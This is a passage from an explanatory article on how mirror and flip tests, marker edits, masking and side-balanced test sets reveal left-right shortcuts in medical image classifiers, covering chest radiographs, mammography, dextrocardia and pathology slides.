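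The tester should repeat the edit on many radiographs, because the same marker might matter in an uncertain case and have little effect in an obvious one. The results should be reported separately for "L" and "R" and for patients with and without the disease. Log odds are useful as well as probabilities, because a probability close to 100% barely changes even when the marker has a large effect, as happened with DeGrave and colleagues' positive radiograph.

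### Heatmaps that stayed on the same side

A heatmap should move with the anatomy. If *H*(*x*) is the heatmap for image *x*, a network that looks at a patch of pneumonia in one lung should satisfy

*H*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*H*(*x*))

so that the highlighted area crosses to the other side of the picture along with the pneumonia. Wang, Som and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Classification via Orthogonality Constraint*, found that this didn't happen in their COVID-19 networks.

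Wang and colleagues started from DarkCovidNet, an existing network that sorts chest radiographs into COVID-19, pneumonia and no findings. They trained four versions: one unchanged, one with random flips and small shifts of the training images, one with a penalty for learning overlapping features, and one with both the penalty and the altered images. Accuracy rose from 78.5% for the unchanged version to 83.3% for the version with both changes. They then mirrored test images and compared the heatmaps. In all four versions, the highlighted regions shifted only slightly. In COVID-19 images, for example, the heatmaps for the version with both changes still highlighted the right side of the lung. They conclude that the network still lacked robustness to transformed images.

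The network can learn to favor one side of the picture because its last layer gives each position in a 13 by 13 grid its own weight, so a feature can count for more at one position than at another. Training with flips doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it rewards the network for giving the same answer to an image and its reflection, but not for basing that answer on the same part of the body.

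The collection could also have encouraged reliance on fixed features of the picture. Its 125 COVID-19 images and 1,000 other images came from different public sources, the same mixture that misled other COVID-19 classifiers. But the study reports no scores or diagnoses for the mirrored images, only heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether the flip changed any answers. Heatmaps can also be imprecise. These results are still a good reason to run a paired flip test on such a network.

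### Making both breasts alike

Removing a left-right difference sometimes reveals more than reversing it. Mirai is a network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening examination with two views of each breast. Jon Donnelly and his colleagues at Duke University wanted to try it on public collections that had images of only one breast. They mirrored each image to stand in for the missing side, and Mirai predicted a low risk every time. When they then made the two sides of complete examinations mirror images of each other, Mirai again consistently predicted low risk, even for examinations with lesions that called for medical action.

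Mirai evidently predicted a high risk only when the breasts differed. A visible lesion wasn't enough if an identical one appeared on the other side. In *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Donnelly says this discovery allowed the team to design a much simpler network, AsymMirai. It keeps the first part of Mirai, which extracts features from each view, and replaces the rest with a calculation of how much the two breasts differ at each location. The largest difference in each view determines the risk.

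For cancer within one year, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 and Mirai had 0.84. Within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. The two networks' scores had a correlation of about 0.7. The first experiment used perfect mirror-image pairs of breasts, which never occur naturally, but AsymMirai's results on ordinary examinations make it much less likely that the experiment showed only how Mirai handles strange inputs. They also suggest that Mirai uses more than asymmetry, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in its scores unexplained.

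Radiologists also compare the breasts when they look for cancer, so this reliance on side isn't a shortcut in the sense of a misleading cue. But a left-right difference can have a cause unrelated to cancer. RSNA describes a woman with implants in both breasts who got a moderate risk score from AsymMirai because one view left out the implant on one side. Mirai correctly gave her a low score, and she did not develop cancer. Another woman got a high AsymMirai score, apparently because of poor positioning in one view, and Mirai's score for her was also wrong. The method can still work when both breasts have cancer, since tumours are rarely exact mirror images. AsymMirai gave a high score to a woman who was diagnosed with invasive cancer in both breasts 20 months later.

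An ordinary flip test might not have revealed any of this. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* describes a network that uses |*a* − *b*|, the absolute difference between the features of the left breast (*a*) and the right breast (*b*). Exchanging the breasts doesn't change this difference, but making *b* equal to *a*, as the mirrored examinations did for Mirai, reduces it to zero.

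### Answering from expected anatomy

A program can also answer questions about left and right from general knowledge of anatomy, without using the image. Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 4,878 computed tomography (CT) cross-sections of the abdomen. They asked questions such as whether the liver is to the right of the stomach, and told the models to answer from the image, not from anatomy. They had rotated and flipped the images at random, so the usual arrangement of the organs gave no clue to the correct answer.

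The researchers scored the left-right answers twice, once against the picture and once against normal anatomy.

| Model | Agreed with the picture | Agreed with normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |

All four models performed at chance on the picture, but GPT-4o gave the textbook answer three times out of four. It did better than chance in the orientations where left and right in the picture matched the patient's. Its overall average was close to 50%, so it must have done worse than chance in some other orientations, as a model that follows the textbook would. The paper describes the results for the other orientations only as chance-level.

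A second experiment tested whether GPT-4o could detect the organs' positions at all. The researchers put a letter on each organ and asked about above and below as well as left and right. When the questions included both the letters and the organs' names, accuracy was about 60%. When they included only the letters, it exceeded 85%. Removing the names also raised Pixtral's accuracy, from 55% to 76%, in a test that used coloured dots instead of letters. The pictures were the same, so the names must have caused many of the errors, probably by prompting the models to rely on expected anatomy. Some names, such as "left kidney", also contain a direction, which may have contributed to the errors.

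Wolf and colleagues accept that their explanation fits only GPT-4o and Pixtral. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 also did poorly with markers on a blank white background, so these two models seem to have trouble with relative position in general.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) told vision-language models in the prompt that an image probably showed unusual anatomy and that they should answer otherwise only if they saw evidence for it. Accuracy improved substantially on images of unusual anatomy and fell to a similar extent on normal ones. The experiment shows that the stated expectation influences the answer, but it doesn't show at what stage of processing this happens.

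Newer general-purpose models can determine left and right from the image itself, at least in everyday images. These models divide an image into patches and give each patch a position code. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), researchers mirrored the codes without changing the patches. This reversed 95.7% of the "left" answers and 92.3% of the "right" answers from Qwen3-VL-4B. The questions weren't about organs, so the models might still rely on textbook anatomy over the image when given medical images.

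In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mirroring the codes reversed all of the "right" answers but only 62.2% of the "left" answers. The model already answered "left" to 71.0% of the questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. Part of the effect therefore came from the model defaulting to "left" when the input became confusing. A disease classifier might similarly default to "no disease" when a letter is reversed. Testers can check for this by counting changes from "yes" to "no" separately from changes from "no" to "yes".

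### Masking parts of the image

Masking can show whether a classifier works without the part of the body it is supposed to examine. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a public collection. One network learned from complete images, and others from images without the lungs or with only the lungs. The researchers removed the lungs either along their outline or as a rectangle, because a lung-shaped black area still reveals the size of the lungs.

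The network trained on complete images had an AUC of 0.86 for fluid around the lungs when the researchers blacked out the lungs along their outline. When they left only the lungs visible, the AUC was 0.47, slightly below chance. With the whole rectangle around the lungs visible, it was 0.91. The 0.47 is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because fluid around the lungs may lie outside the outline, and the network was not trained on images of lungs on a black background. Networks trained on images without the rectangle provide stronger evidence. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia.

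The remaining parts of the image therefore contained a signal that networks could detect but a doctor apparently couldn't. A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at images without the lungs and found only two of the 35 cases of the study's five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the outline of the lungs is missing. Sourget and colleagues had randomly flipped the training images, but the networks still learned cues outside the lungs.

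As with the limb radiographs and mammograms, images with everything but the marker masked can show that the marker predicts the labels, but not whether a classifier given the whole image uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier studies with a similar finding, that networks often encode a patient's age or sex without this always making their predictions unfair. Blacking out only the marker in images given to a trained classifier tests use more directly, provided that blacking out an equally large patch elsewhere has less effect.

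Masking also can't reveal a shortcut inside the relevant organ. The same researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 1,345 retinal photographs. Networks trained and tested on the optic disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for networks trained and tested with the disc hidden. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the mask for only one of the two groups of patients, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.00. The network was using the apparent size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma on its own. A heatmap that highlighted the disc would still look sensible. Similarly, a heatmap centred on the heart can't distinguish a network that measures the heart from one that relies on which way it points.

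### Balancing the test set by side

A test set balanced by side uses real images without any editing. It has equal numbers of left-sided images with disease, left-sided images without it, right-sided images with disease and right-sided images without it. The collection invented at the start, in which "L" accompanied 90% of the diseased images, shows why the balance matters. Suppose a classifier performs as follows:

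| Marker and diagnosis | Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "L", disease | 450 | 95% |
| "L", no disease | 50 | 60% |
| "R", disease | 50 | 60% |
| "R", no disease | 450 | 95% |

The classifier's accuracy on the whole collection is 91.5%. It would be 77.5% if each group had the same number of images, and 63.5% if the link between letter and disease were reversed. The overall accuracy is high despite this problem because the groups in which the letter suggests the wrong diagnosis are small. Accuracy estimates for small groups are also uncertain. If a classifier gets 30 of 50 images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

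A gap between the groups doesn't prove that the marker caused it, because patients with right-sided disease might have smaller lesions or come from another clinic. The chest-drain comparison by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had the same limitation. A four-way edit on images from the weak groups could show whether the marker is responsible, because it changes the marker and leaves the patient the same.

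### Testing at another hospital

A drop in performance on outside data can suggest a shortcut, but it can have many other causes. Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on radiographs from ChestX-ray14, an American collection. For fluid around the lungs, the network trained on complete images had an AUC of 0.72, well below its AUC on images from the dataset it was trained on. The network trained on images with the rectangular area containing the lungs removed had an AUC of 0.58, which fits the idea that cues outside the lungs don't transfer well.

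However, the performance of the network trained only on that rectangle also dropped, from at least 0.85 to 0.67. Shortcuts outside the lungs can't have caused this drop. The populations and labels differ, and the researchers used complete images for the external test, which included parts of the chest that were missing from this network's training images.

Good performance at an outside hospital isn't conclusive either, because a cue can correlate with the diagnosis in the same way at both hospitals, as the patient's sex did in the COVID-19 collections. An outside hospital is useful for testing reliance on side only if side and disease are linked differently there, so a tester has to check that before interpreting the score.

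### Automatic detection

The methods described so far require someone to suspect a particular cue. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for signs of a shortcut inside the network instead. A neural network processes an image in layers, and prediction depth is the number of layers it needs to reach its final answer. Shortcuts are often simpler than signs of disease, so a network that relies on one should reach its answer in fewer layers.

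*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes the test. The researchers trained one network on ordinary images and another on images with an added mark, such as a small red square, that matched one diagnosis perfectly. They then gave both networks the same test images, in which the mark was equally common in both diagnoses, and compared the networks' average prediction depths with a statistical test. Boland and colleagues also used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, to identify the layers where the shortcut appeared. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity was related both to the layer where it appeared and to how heavily the network relied on it.

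A side marker might be hard to detect in this way. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared shortcuts spread across the whole image with shortcuts confined to one spot. Noise across the image made the network overconfident in its earliest layers, but a local mark did so only in later ones. A letter in the corner is a local mark, so its effect may appear at about the same depth as signs of disease.

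The method also needs a comparison network that hasn't learned the shortcut, which is easy to provide when researchers have added the mark themselves. In a hospital archive where nearly every image has a marker, researchers would first have to identify the cue and remove it. Once they had identified it, a simpler test would be to edit the marker and check whether the classifier's output changes.

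## When do mirror tests miss real asymmetry in radiographs?

A dataset mirror test on hand radiographs can give exactly 50% accuracy, even though a right hand is easy to tell from its mirror image. This happens when the dataset has equal numbers of left and right hands, because a mirrored left hand looks like a right hand and vice versa. If the numbers are unequal, the test mostly measures the imbalance.

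### Pooling left and right hands

As with the eyes, *R*(*x*) and *L*(*x*) are the probabilities of image *x* among right-sided and left-sided images, and *T* is reflection. Assume that the two hands are exact mirror images, so that *L*(*x*) = *R*(*T*(*x*)). If right hands make up a share *p* of the collection, then

*D*(*x*) = *p R*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *L*(*x*)

Reflection turns every right hand into a left one and vice versa, so

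*D*(*T*(*x*)) = *p L*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *R*(*x*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

*D*(*x*) − *D*(*T*(*x*)) = (2*p* − 1) × (*R*(*x*) − *L*(*x*))

When *p* is 0.5, the difference is zero for every image, and no network can beat chance. For other values of *p*, suppose that a network can always tell a right hand from a left one. The total variation distance between *R* and *L* is then 1, and the distance between originals and reflections is |2*p* − 1|. The best accuracy is half of 1 plus the distance between originals and reflections, which equals the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

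For example, suppose a dataset has 60 right hands and 40 left hands. Their reflections look like 60 left hands and 40 right hands. The best rule for telling originals from reflections is to answer "original" for anything that looks like a right hand and "reflection" for anything that looks like a left hand, which is correct for 60 of the 100 originals and 60 of the 100 reflections. This 60% accuracy comes only from the dataset having more right hands than left hands.

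Other comparisons of the same radiographs answer different questions:

| Groups to tell apart | Best accuracy if the hands are exact mirror images | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection and its reflections | 50% to 100%, depending on *p* | Does one side outnumber the other? |
| Right hands and their reflections | 100% | Does a right hand differ from its mirror image? |
| Right hands and left hands | 100% | Does the image show which hand it is? |
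| Right hands and mirrored left hands | 50% | Do the hands differ in any other way? |

Kang and colleagues made the last two comparisons with eyes.

Real hands are not exact mirror images. Suppose, as an invented example, that one bone looks thick in 55% of right hands and 45% of left hands because most people are right-handed. If that bone is the only clue, a classifier can tell right hands from mirrored left hands with at most 55% accuracy. A mirror test on a balanced collection also gives 55%, because it amounts to the same comparison.

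In a collection with 60% right hands, however, the best accuracy is 60% with or without the difference in the bones. The network does best by answering "original" for everything that looks like a right hand, whether the bone is thick or thin. A moderate imbalance can therefore hide a real difference completely. Researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of left and right images, but a result above 50% could still come from the equipment, as in the eye studies.

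### Networks that cannot tell left from right

A paired flip test can also miss real asymmetry when a model was trained with flip augmentation, which many developers use to add mirrored copies of the training images under unchanged labels. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) flips training images with 50% probability and describes its alterations as affecting features unimportant for recognising the disease. *Automated diagnosis of pneumothorax using an ensemble of convolutional neural networks* (2018) also considers left-right flips acceptable. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) flips half the images in the heaviest of its three augmentation settings and none in the other two.

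Lin and colleagues point out that flip augmentation assumes an image and its mirror image are equally likely. This isn't true of chest radiographs, because the heart is nearly always on the left. A network trained on flipped copies may pass a paired flip test because it can no longer tell left from right.

Dextrocardia, in which the heart points to the right, shows what this can cost. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *PediCXR*, published 9,125 chest radiographs of children under ten from a hospital in Vietnam. Radiologists marked dextrocardia in 16 of the 7,728 training images. Suppose that these 16 images were exact mirror images of ordinary chests and that a developer flipped half of all the training images at random:

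| Training images | Heart on the usual side of the picture | Heart on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Without flips: dextrocardia | 0 | 16 |
| Without flips: all others | 7,712 | 0 |
| With flips: dextrocardia | 8 | 8 |
| With flips: all others | 3,856 | 3,856 |

Without flips, the position of the heart identifies every case. With flips, dextrocardia accounts for 8 of 3,864 images in either column, or 0.2%, so the network can't use the heart's position to detect it. The best it can do is give every image the same low score for dextrocardia. That score doesn't change when an image is mirrored, so the network passes the flip test perfectly but misses every case.

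A side marker could help distinguish a flipped image from real dextrocardia, because flipping reverses the marker's letter. However, Pham and colleagues removed text from the images by hand to protect patients' privacy, and this may have removed digital markers too.

Most of the 16 cases were probably not exact mirror images. Only five training images have the label "stomach on the right side", so at least 11 children with dextrocardia did not have that label. If their stomachs were on the left, their hearts and stomachs were on opposite sides. A flip does not change that, so a network trained with flips could learn to recognise it. The only cases it could not recognise would be those of complete situs inversus, where all the organs are mirrored.

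Complete situs inversus is usually less dangerous than reversal of the heart alone. *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Patient with Right-Sided Heart* estimates that about 3% of people with the condition have a structural heart defect, and *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient* reports that defects are more common when only the heart is reversed. But the second article also warns that an unexpected heart position can delay diagnosis in an emergency.

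Failing to distinguish left from right may do no harm in a classifier that reports only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It may even help, since a network trained with flipped images has processed thousands of hearts on the right and is less likely to misclassify one as pneumonia. The failure matters if the program is supposed to report dextrocardia or the side of a finding.

When a program reports which side something is on, giving the same answer after the image is flipped is an error. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on everyday photographs and found that it gave the same answer to an image and its reflection for 46% of left-right questions, mostly because it answered "left" both times.

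### Hearts on the right

No published study seems to have measured how reliably chest X-ray classifiers handle dextrocardia or situs inversus, or whether flip augmentation makes them less reliable in these cases. The calculation above is therefore an untested prediction.

Such a study would be difficult because cases are so rare. *An Abnormal Chest Radiograph*, a teaching case from the American Academy of Family Physicians, estimates that about one person in 12,000 has dextrocardia. The article on coronary intervention gives one in 8,000 to one in 10,000 for only the subtype with situs inversus. These estimates are evidently rough, since a subtype can't be more common than the whole condition.

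*PadChest* (2019), a collection of more than 160,000 images, lists dextrocardia in 14 studies. The *PediCXR* test set has three cases. If a classifier found all three, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 29%. *Knowledge-enhanced Visual-Language Pre-training on Chest Radiology Images* (2023) scored a network on all 193 PadChest labels, but this general benchmark does not test how the network responds to mirrored anatomy.

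*Accelerating cardiac diffusion tensor imaging with deep learning-based tensor de-noising* describes a network that reconstructs the direction of heart muscle fibres from MRI. Its developers trained it without any patients with situs inversus, whose fibres form a partly reversed spiral, and then tested it on such patients. A similar test for chest radiographs would need cases from many hospitals, since one hospital would rarely have enough.

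The cases would also need checking, because some may be mirrored radiographs of ordinary patients. Radiology Masterclass' *Dextrocardia with situs inversus* shows a real case beside a false one. In the false case, the radiographer had accidentally flipped and mislabelled the digital image, and a doctor found the heartbeat in its normal place on the left. Radiopaedia's *spurious dextrocardia* describes a radiograph that someone saved back to front and then marked on the wrong side. Only the patient's earlier images revealed the mistake. According to the COVID-19 case report, doctors also commonly make the opposite error, reading situs inversus as normal because they view the film reversed.

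Data cleaning can therefore remove the patients a tester needs. Pham and colleagues discarded images with an incorrect orientation, and a radiograph of a child with complete situs inversus might have looked like one of them. Automatic checks don't necessarily solve the problem. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to classify chest radiographs as upright, upside down, or turned to the left or right. It reached an AUC of 1.00 for every category, but it had no category for mirrored images, so it would presumably classify a mirrored upright chest as upright.

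A real case and a mirrored image also require opposite answers about which side is left. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert, 2026) reports a test in which programs drew boxes around structures such as the left collarbone on ordinary and mirrored radiographs. The score was each box's overlap with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. An earlier program, RadVLM, averaged 0.60 on ordinary images and 0.11 on mirrored ones, while AnatomiX averaged 0.73 and 0.71. AnatomiX also found the correct structures in a small set of mirrored images from which the researchers had removed the markers by hand.

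In this test, the correct box for the left lung evidently moved across the picture with the lung. RadVLM seems to have relied on position in the picture, and AnatomiX on the arrangement of the organs. Hashmi and colleagues treat AnatomiX's result as genuine anatomical understanding, and its behaviour is correct for a mirrored image of an ordinary patient. But in a correctly displayed radiograph of a patient with situs inversus, the lung beside the tip of the heart is the right lung. A program that relies on the arrangement of the organs would call it the left lung, which could lead a clinician to put a chest drain in the wrong side. A program that relies on position, as RadVLM seems to, would label the lung correctly.

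Hashmi and colleagues did not test patients with situs inversus, so this is an inference from how the programs behaved on mirrored images. Wolf and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that rely on textbook anatomy, and mention organs displaced by surgery or tumours as well as situs inversus. To give the right answer for both mirrored images and images of patients with situs inversus, a program needs a trustworthy marker or other information about the patient.

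### Shortcuts that survive a flip

Suppose a classifier's score depends only on a feature *g* of the image, so that *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)). If a reflection *T* leaves *g* unchanged, then *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), and a paired flip test shows no change even though the classifier relies entirely on *g*.

Many marker shortcuts survive a flip, because a bright marker stays bright and a missing marker stays missing. The mammography network that apparently learned to recognise missing markers could therefore have passed a flip test. So could a network that identifies a hospital by the size or thickness of its marker letters, or one that relies on chest drains.

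A mirror test can miss even a shortcut based on the marker letter if the developer used flip augmentation. In such a training set, "L" and reversed "L" both go with the disease, and "R" and reversed "R" both go with its absence. The network can learn all four shapes. When a tester flips an image with an "L", the network gives the same score as before because it has learned to associate the reversed "L" with the disease too.

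Swapping or erasing the marker is a better test of these shortcuts. To test the effect of the marker's brightness and size, a tester could add markers to images that have none and see whether the diagnosis changes. These could be modeled on the ones in *FleXray* (2026), a program that outlines structures in X-rays. Its training procedure stamps an "L" or "R" at a random place in the image, with a height between 3% and 10% of the image's height and a brightness between 80% and 100% of the maximum.

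Mitsuyama and colleagues removed side markers by blanking a 48-pixel border around their external test images. This is quicker than editing each marker, but it misses markers further in and can remove anatomy near the edge.

### Small and rare asymmetries

Networks usually work with reduced images, which can erase a small asymmetry before the test begins. The training images in *PediCXR* have a median size of 1,643 by 1,349 pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, the input size in the B-cos study, each pixel replaces about 44 of the original ones. A fracture line two pixels wide would shrink to about a third of a pixel and might disappear. A marker letter of the size used in *FleXray* would still be 7 to 22 pixels high, so reduction tends to remove fine anatomical differences but leave the marker legible.

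Small abnormalities are difficult for diagnostic networks too. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) set the thresholds of nine models to detect 95% of cases, then measured the share of unaffected images they correctly cleared. This share averaged 34% for findings spread across the lungs but 15% for findings confined to one spot. The study didn't involve mirroring, but a network that struggles to find a small spot will also struggle to learn that such spots are more common on one side.

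Rare asymmetries can be equally hard to detect. Suppose a balanced collection of hands is symmetric except that 2% of the right hands and none of the left hands show a particular finding. The best possible accuracy in a mirror test is then 51%. Even if the network reached that accuracy, researchers would need about 15,000 independent test images for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

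In chest radiographs, the heart's position shows whether almost any image has been mirrored, so a good network should score close to 100% on a mirror test whether or not there are weaker asymmetries. Researchers who want to know if a disease is more common in one lung have to count how often it occurs in each, or hide the heart and other clues to orientation before running the test.

Averages can also hide a large effect on a few patients. If a flip changes the score by 0.6 for 10 patients and by 0.005 for the other 990, the mean absolute change is only 0.011. Similarly, a classifier that missed all three cases of dextrocardia in the *PediCXR* test set would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

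*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that overall accuracy on ordinary diagnostic questions can hide failures on particular diagnoses. It tested five models on 6,048 questions about chest radiographs, and two of them detected no cases of pneumothorax. MedGemma, the most accurate model overall, detected 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but also reported it in 68% of the images without it. An average flip test result could hide similar failures, so testers should report results for each diagnosis and look individually at the patients whose scores change most.

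### When a changed output is correct

A mirror test can also make a good classifier look bad. Flipping a radiograph of a healthy chest puts the heart on the right, which in an ordinary patient could mean that fluid or air has pushed it there. A classifier that reports a displaced heart has described the flipped image correctly.

Some diagnoses concern structures that normally lie in one place. *Automatic prediction of left cardiac chamber enlargement from chest radiographs*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology, describes a network that detected enlargement of the left atrium better than specialist radiologists did. An enlarged left atrium changes particular parts of the heart's outline. If such a network scored a flipped radiograph differently, the likely reason would be that it relies on those changes appearing in their normal place.

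A disease can also favour one side. In congenital diaphragmatic hernia, a hole in the diaphragm lets abdominal organs move into the chest before birth, and roughly four in five cases are on the left. Suppose a shadow has a 50% chance of being a hernia before its side is considered, and other causes of such shadows are equally common on both sides. Finding the shadow on the left multiplies the odds of a hernia by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and raises the probability to 62%, while finding it on the right multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and lowers it to 29%. Mirroring the image would therefore change the correct score by 33 percentage points, even if the flip altered nothing else relevant.

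The classifier's preference for left-sided hernias comes from how the diaphragm develops, so using it isn't a shortcut. But the classifier will miss more hernias on the right, so its developers should report the detection rate for each side.

With a rare disease, however, a training collection can easily exaggerate the tendency to occur on one side and turn it into a shortcut. Only two training images in *PediCXR* show digestive organs in the chest. If both were cases of this hernia, there would be a 64% chance that both were on the left, in which case a network might learn that it never occurs on the right.

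Whether a cue is a shortcut can depend on the patient. On its blog, the company RT Medical describes a patient who had received a pacemaker on the left. AI software marked a pneumothorax on the right side of the follow-up radiograph. RT Medical argues that the vein used for the operation determines which side is plausible, because the needle can puncture the lung beside it. This is a single case from a commercial source, with no figures for how often either side is affected, but the mechanism is clear. Soon after the operation, a pacemaker on the left is a good reason to look for a left-sided pneumothorax. Years later, the pacemaker is still visible, but the needle no longer poses a risk. A network that learned the connection from follow-up radiographs and applied it to every patient with a pacemaker would be using a shortcut.

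Developers can sometimes keep such a cue without letting the classifier rely on it too much. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) adjusts a classifier when the relationship between a disease and another attribute changes, and tests this on chest radiographs with 21 different strengths of that relationship. Applied to side, this would mean correcting an exaggerated preference for one side instead of training the network to ignore side.

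### What each result leaves open

| Result | Possible explanations | A useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mirror test near 50% | The images are symmetric; left and right sides cancel out; the asymmetry is small or rare; the network failed to learn it | Count the images of each side, test each side separately, and add a weak artificial asymmetry |
| Dataset mirror test moderately above 50% | One side outnumbers the other; the anatomy differs slightly; processing left a trace | Balance the sides and repeat the test on images from other equipment |
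| Dataset mirror test near 100% | The heart or other anatomy, markers, or processing gives the reflection away; weaker asymmetries may also be present | Remove the markers, then hide the obvious anatomy |
| Right images and mirrored left images can be told apart | The two sides of the body differ; the equipment or positioning differs after mirroring | Change the camera's or detector's orientation relative to the patient |
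| Paired flip test shows no change | The classifier doesn't use side; it can't tell left from right; it uses a cue that survives the flip; the average hides a few large changes | Change or erase the marker, test patients with situs inversus, and report results by diagnosis |
| Paired flip test shows a change | The classifier uses the marker or a biased link between side and disease; it uses normal anatomy or a real side preference; it handles unfamiliar images badly | Edit the marker and anatomy separately, and compare the size of the effect with the disease's known side preference |

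## What can mirror tests show about pathology slides?

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A slice can lie on the glass with either face up, and the two views are mirror images. If a collection of slides contains both views equally often, they cancel out in a dataset mirror test, just as left and right hands do. None of the slide studies discussed below ran such a test. They checked whether a network's output stays the same when someone rotates or reflects the image, which is a property of the network rather than the tissue.

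### From tissue to image

Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, describe how a laboratory makes a slide. Technicians fix the tissue, usually in a formaldehyde solution, to stop it decaying. A pathologist selects the parts to examine, and technicians soak these in wax and encase them in a wax block. This last step, called embedding, determines the plane of the final image, because the blade later cuts parallel to the block's surface.

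The sections, 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick, float on a water bath until a technician mounts them on glass slides. The tissue is nearly transparent, so it needs a stain, most often haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image. This can contain billions of pixels, so developers usually cut it into small square patches and give the network one patch at a time.

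### Either face up

Sections from the same block may lie at any angle to one another, according to *From Traditional to Deep Learning Approaches in Whole Slide Image Registration* (2025). Software can rotate the images back. A section that has turned over is harder to correct, because no rotation will make it match the others.

Researchers who develop imaging probes for the heart's arteries check the probes' images against microscope sections of the same arteries. In *Spatial orientation of cross-sectional images of coronary arteries*, Thim and Falk (2012) explain that if the section shows the artery from upstream and the probe's image shows it from downstream, a fatty deposit will appear in the wrong place, even though its area will be correct. They say that laboratories can always know which side they are looking at if they follow strict procedures from cutting to mounting.

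Sections can turn over even in careful work. In *CalciMAP*, Bjerke, Rogulina and colleagues (2026) made a small cut in the right half of each mouse brain before slicing it, so they could tell left from right later. They inspected every image by eye and corrected the sections that had flipped during mounting. Sometimes only part of a section had turned over, such as the brainstem. These frozen sections went through a long series of baths before mounting, so they had more chances to turn over than ordinary wax sections do.

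For wax sections, *Protocol for immunodetection of α-synuclein pathology in paraffin-embedded liver tissues* recommends trimming the block into a triangle so that the orientation of each section stays recognisable. The triangle would also show which face is up, but only if all three sides had different lengths, because a triangle with two equal sides looks the same when turned over. The wax dissolves before staining, so the shape helps the technician but does not appear in the finished image.

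It is unclear how often routine diagnostic sections end up flipped over on the slide. Even if they never did, mirror-image views could still arise, because a technician can embed the tissue with either face towards the blade.

This mixing weakens a mirror test in the same way that mirrored files in a hospital archive do. If the best possible accuracy were 60% with every section the same face up, it would fall to 58% with 10% of the sections turned over, and to 50% with half turned over.

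### Slicing a corkscrew

Cutting can hide an asymmetry even if every section has the same face up. In an upright corkscrew, for example, the wire on the near side slants up to the right, and the wire on the far side slants up to the left. A thin lengthwise slice contains only one side, so its slant depends on where the blade cut.

Suppose all the glands in an organ twist like corkscrews in the same direction. If the blade passes through their near and far sides equally often, the two slants will appear equally often in the sections. A dataset mirror test would then give 50%, even though every gland is asymmetric.

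The asymmetry can survive only if the viewer always sees the tissue from the same direction. Sections of a whole mouse brain, all viewed from the front, would meet this condition, as would sections that all show the lining of an organ from the inside, but random pieces of a tumour would not.

### Why patches have no right way up

Researchers often say that tissue patches have no natural orientation. This is a claim about a collection of patches, not about each one. If *D*(*x*) is the probability of patch *x* and *g* is any rotation or reflection of a square, the claim is that

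*D*(*g*(*x*)) = *D*(*x*)

for every patch *x*. A single patch can still have an obvious direction. The epithelial cells that line a gland, for instance, have a top that faces the central opening and a base that faces away from it.

*DiffKillR* (2024) describes a program that predicts this direction using a pathologist's annotations. Copying the annotation from the most similar example cell gave an average error of about 30°. Allowing flips and quarter turns when matching cells reduced the error to about 20°, and the full method reduced it to about 18° at best. The paper's text gives the full method's improvement as 68%, but the angles in its table show an improvement of 42%.

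The cells around a round gland point in every direction, so patches cut from many glands have no common direction. Direction is also different from handedness. An arrow pointing up still points up after a left-right reflection, and it looks identical if its left and right halves match.

### Whole sections of skin

A whole tissue section often has a right way up. According to LabCE's *Skin Specimens*, a page from a training course for laboratory staff, technicians generally embed skin so that the blade cuts at right angles to its surface. The section then shows the outer layer along one edge and the deeper layers below it.

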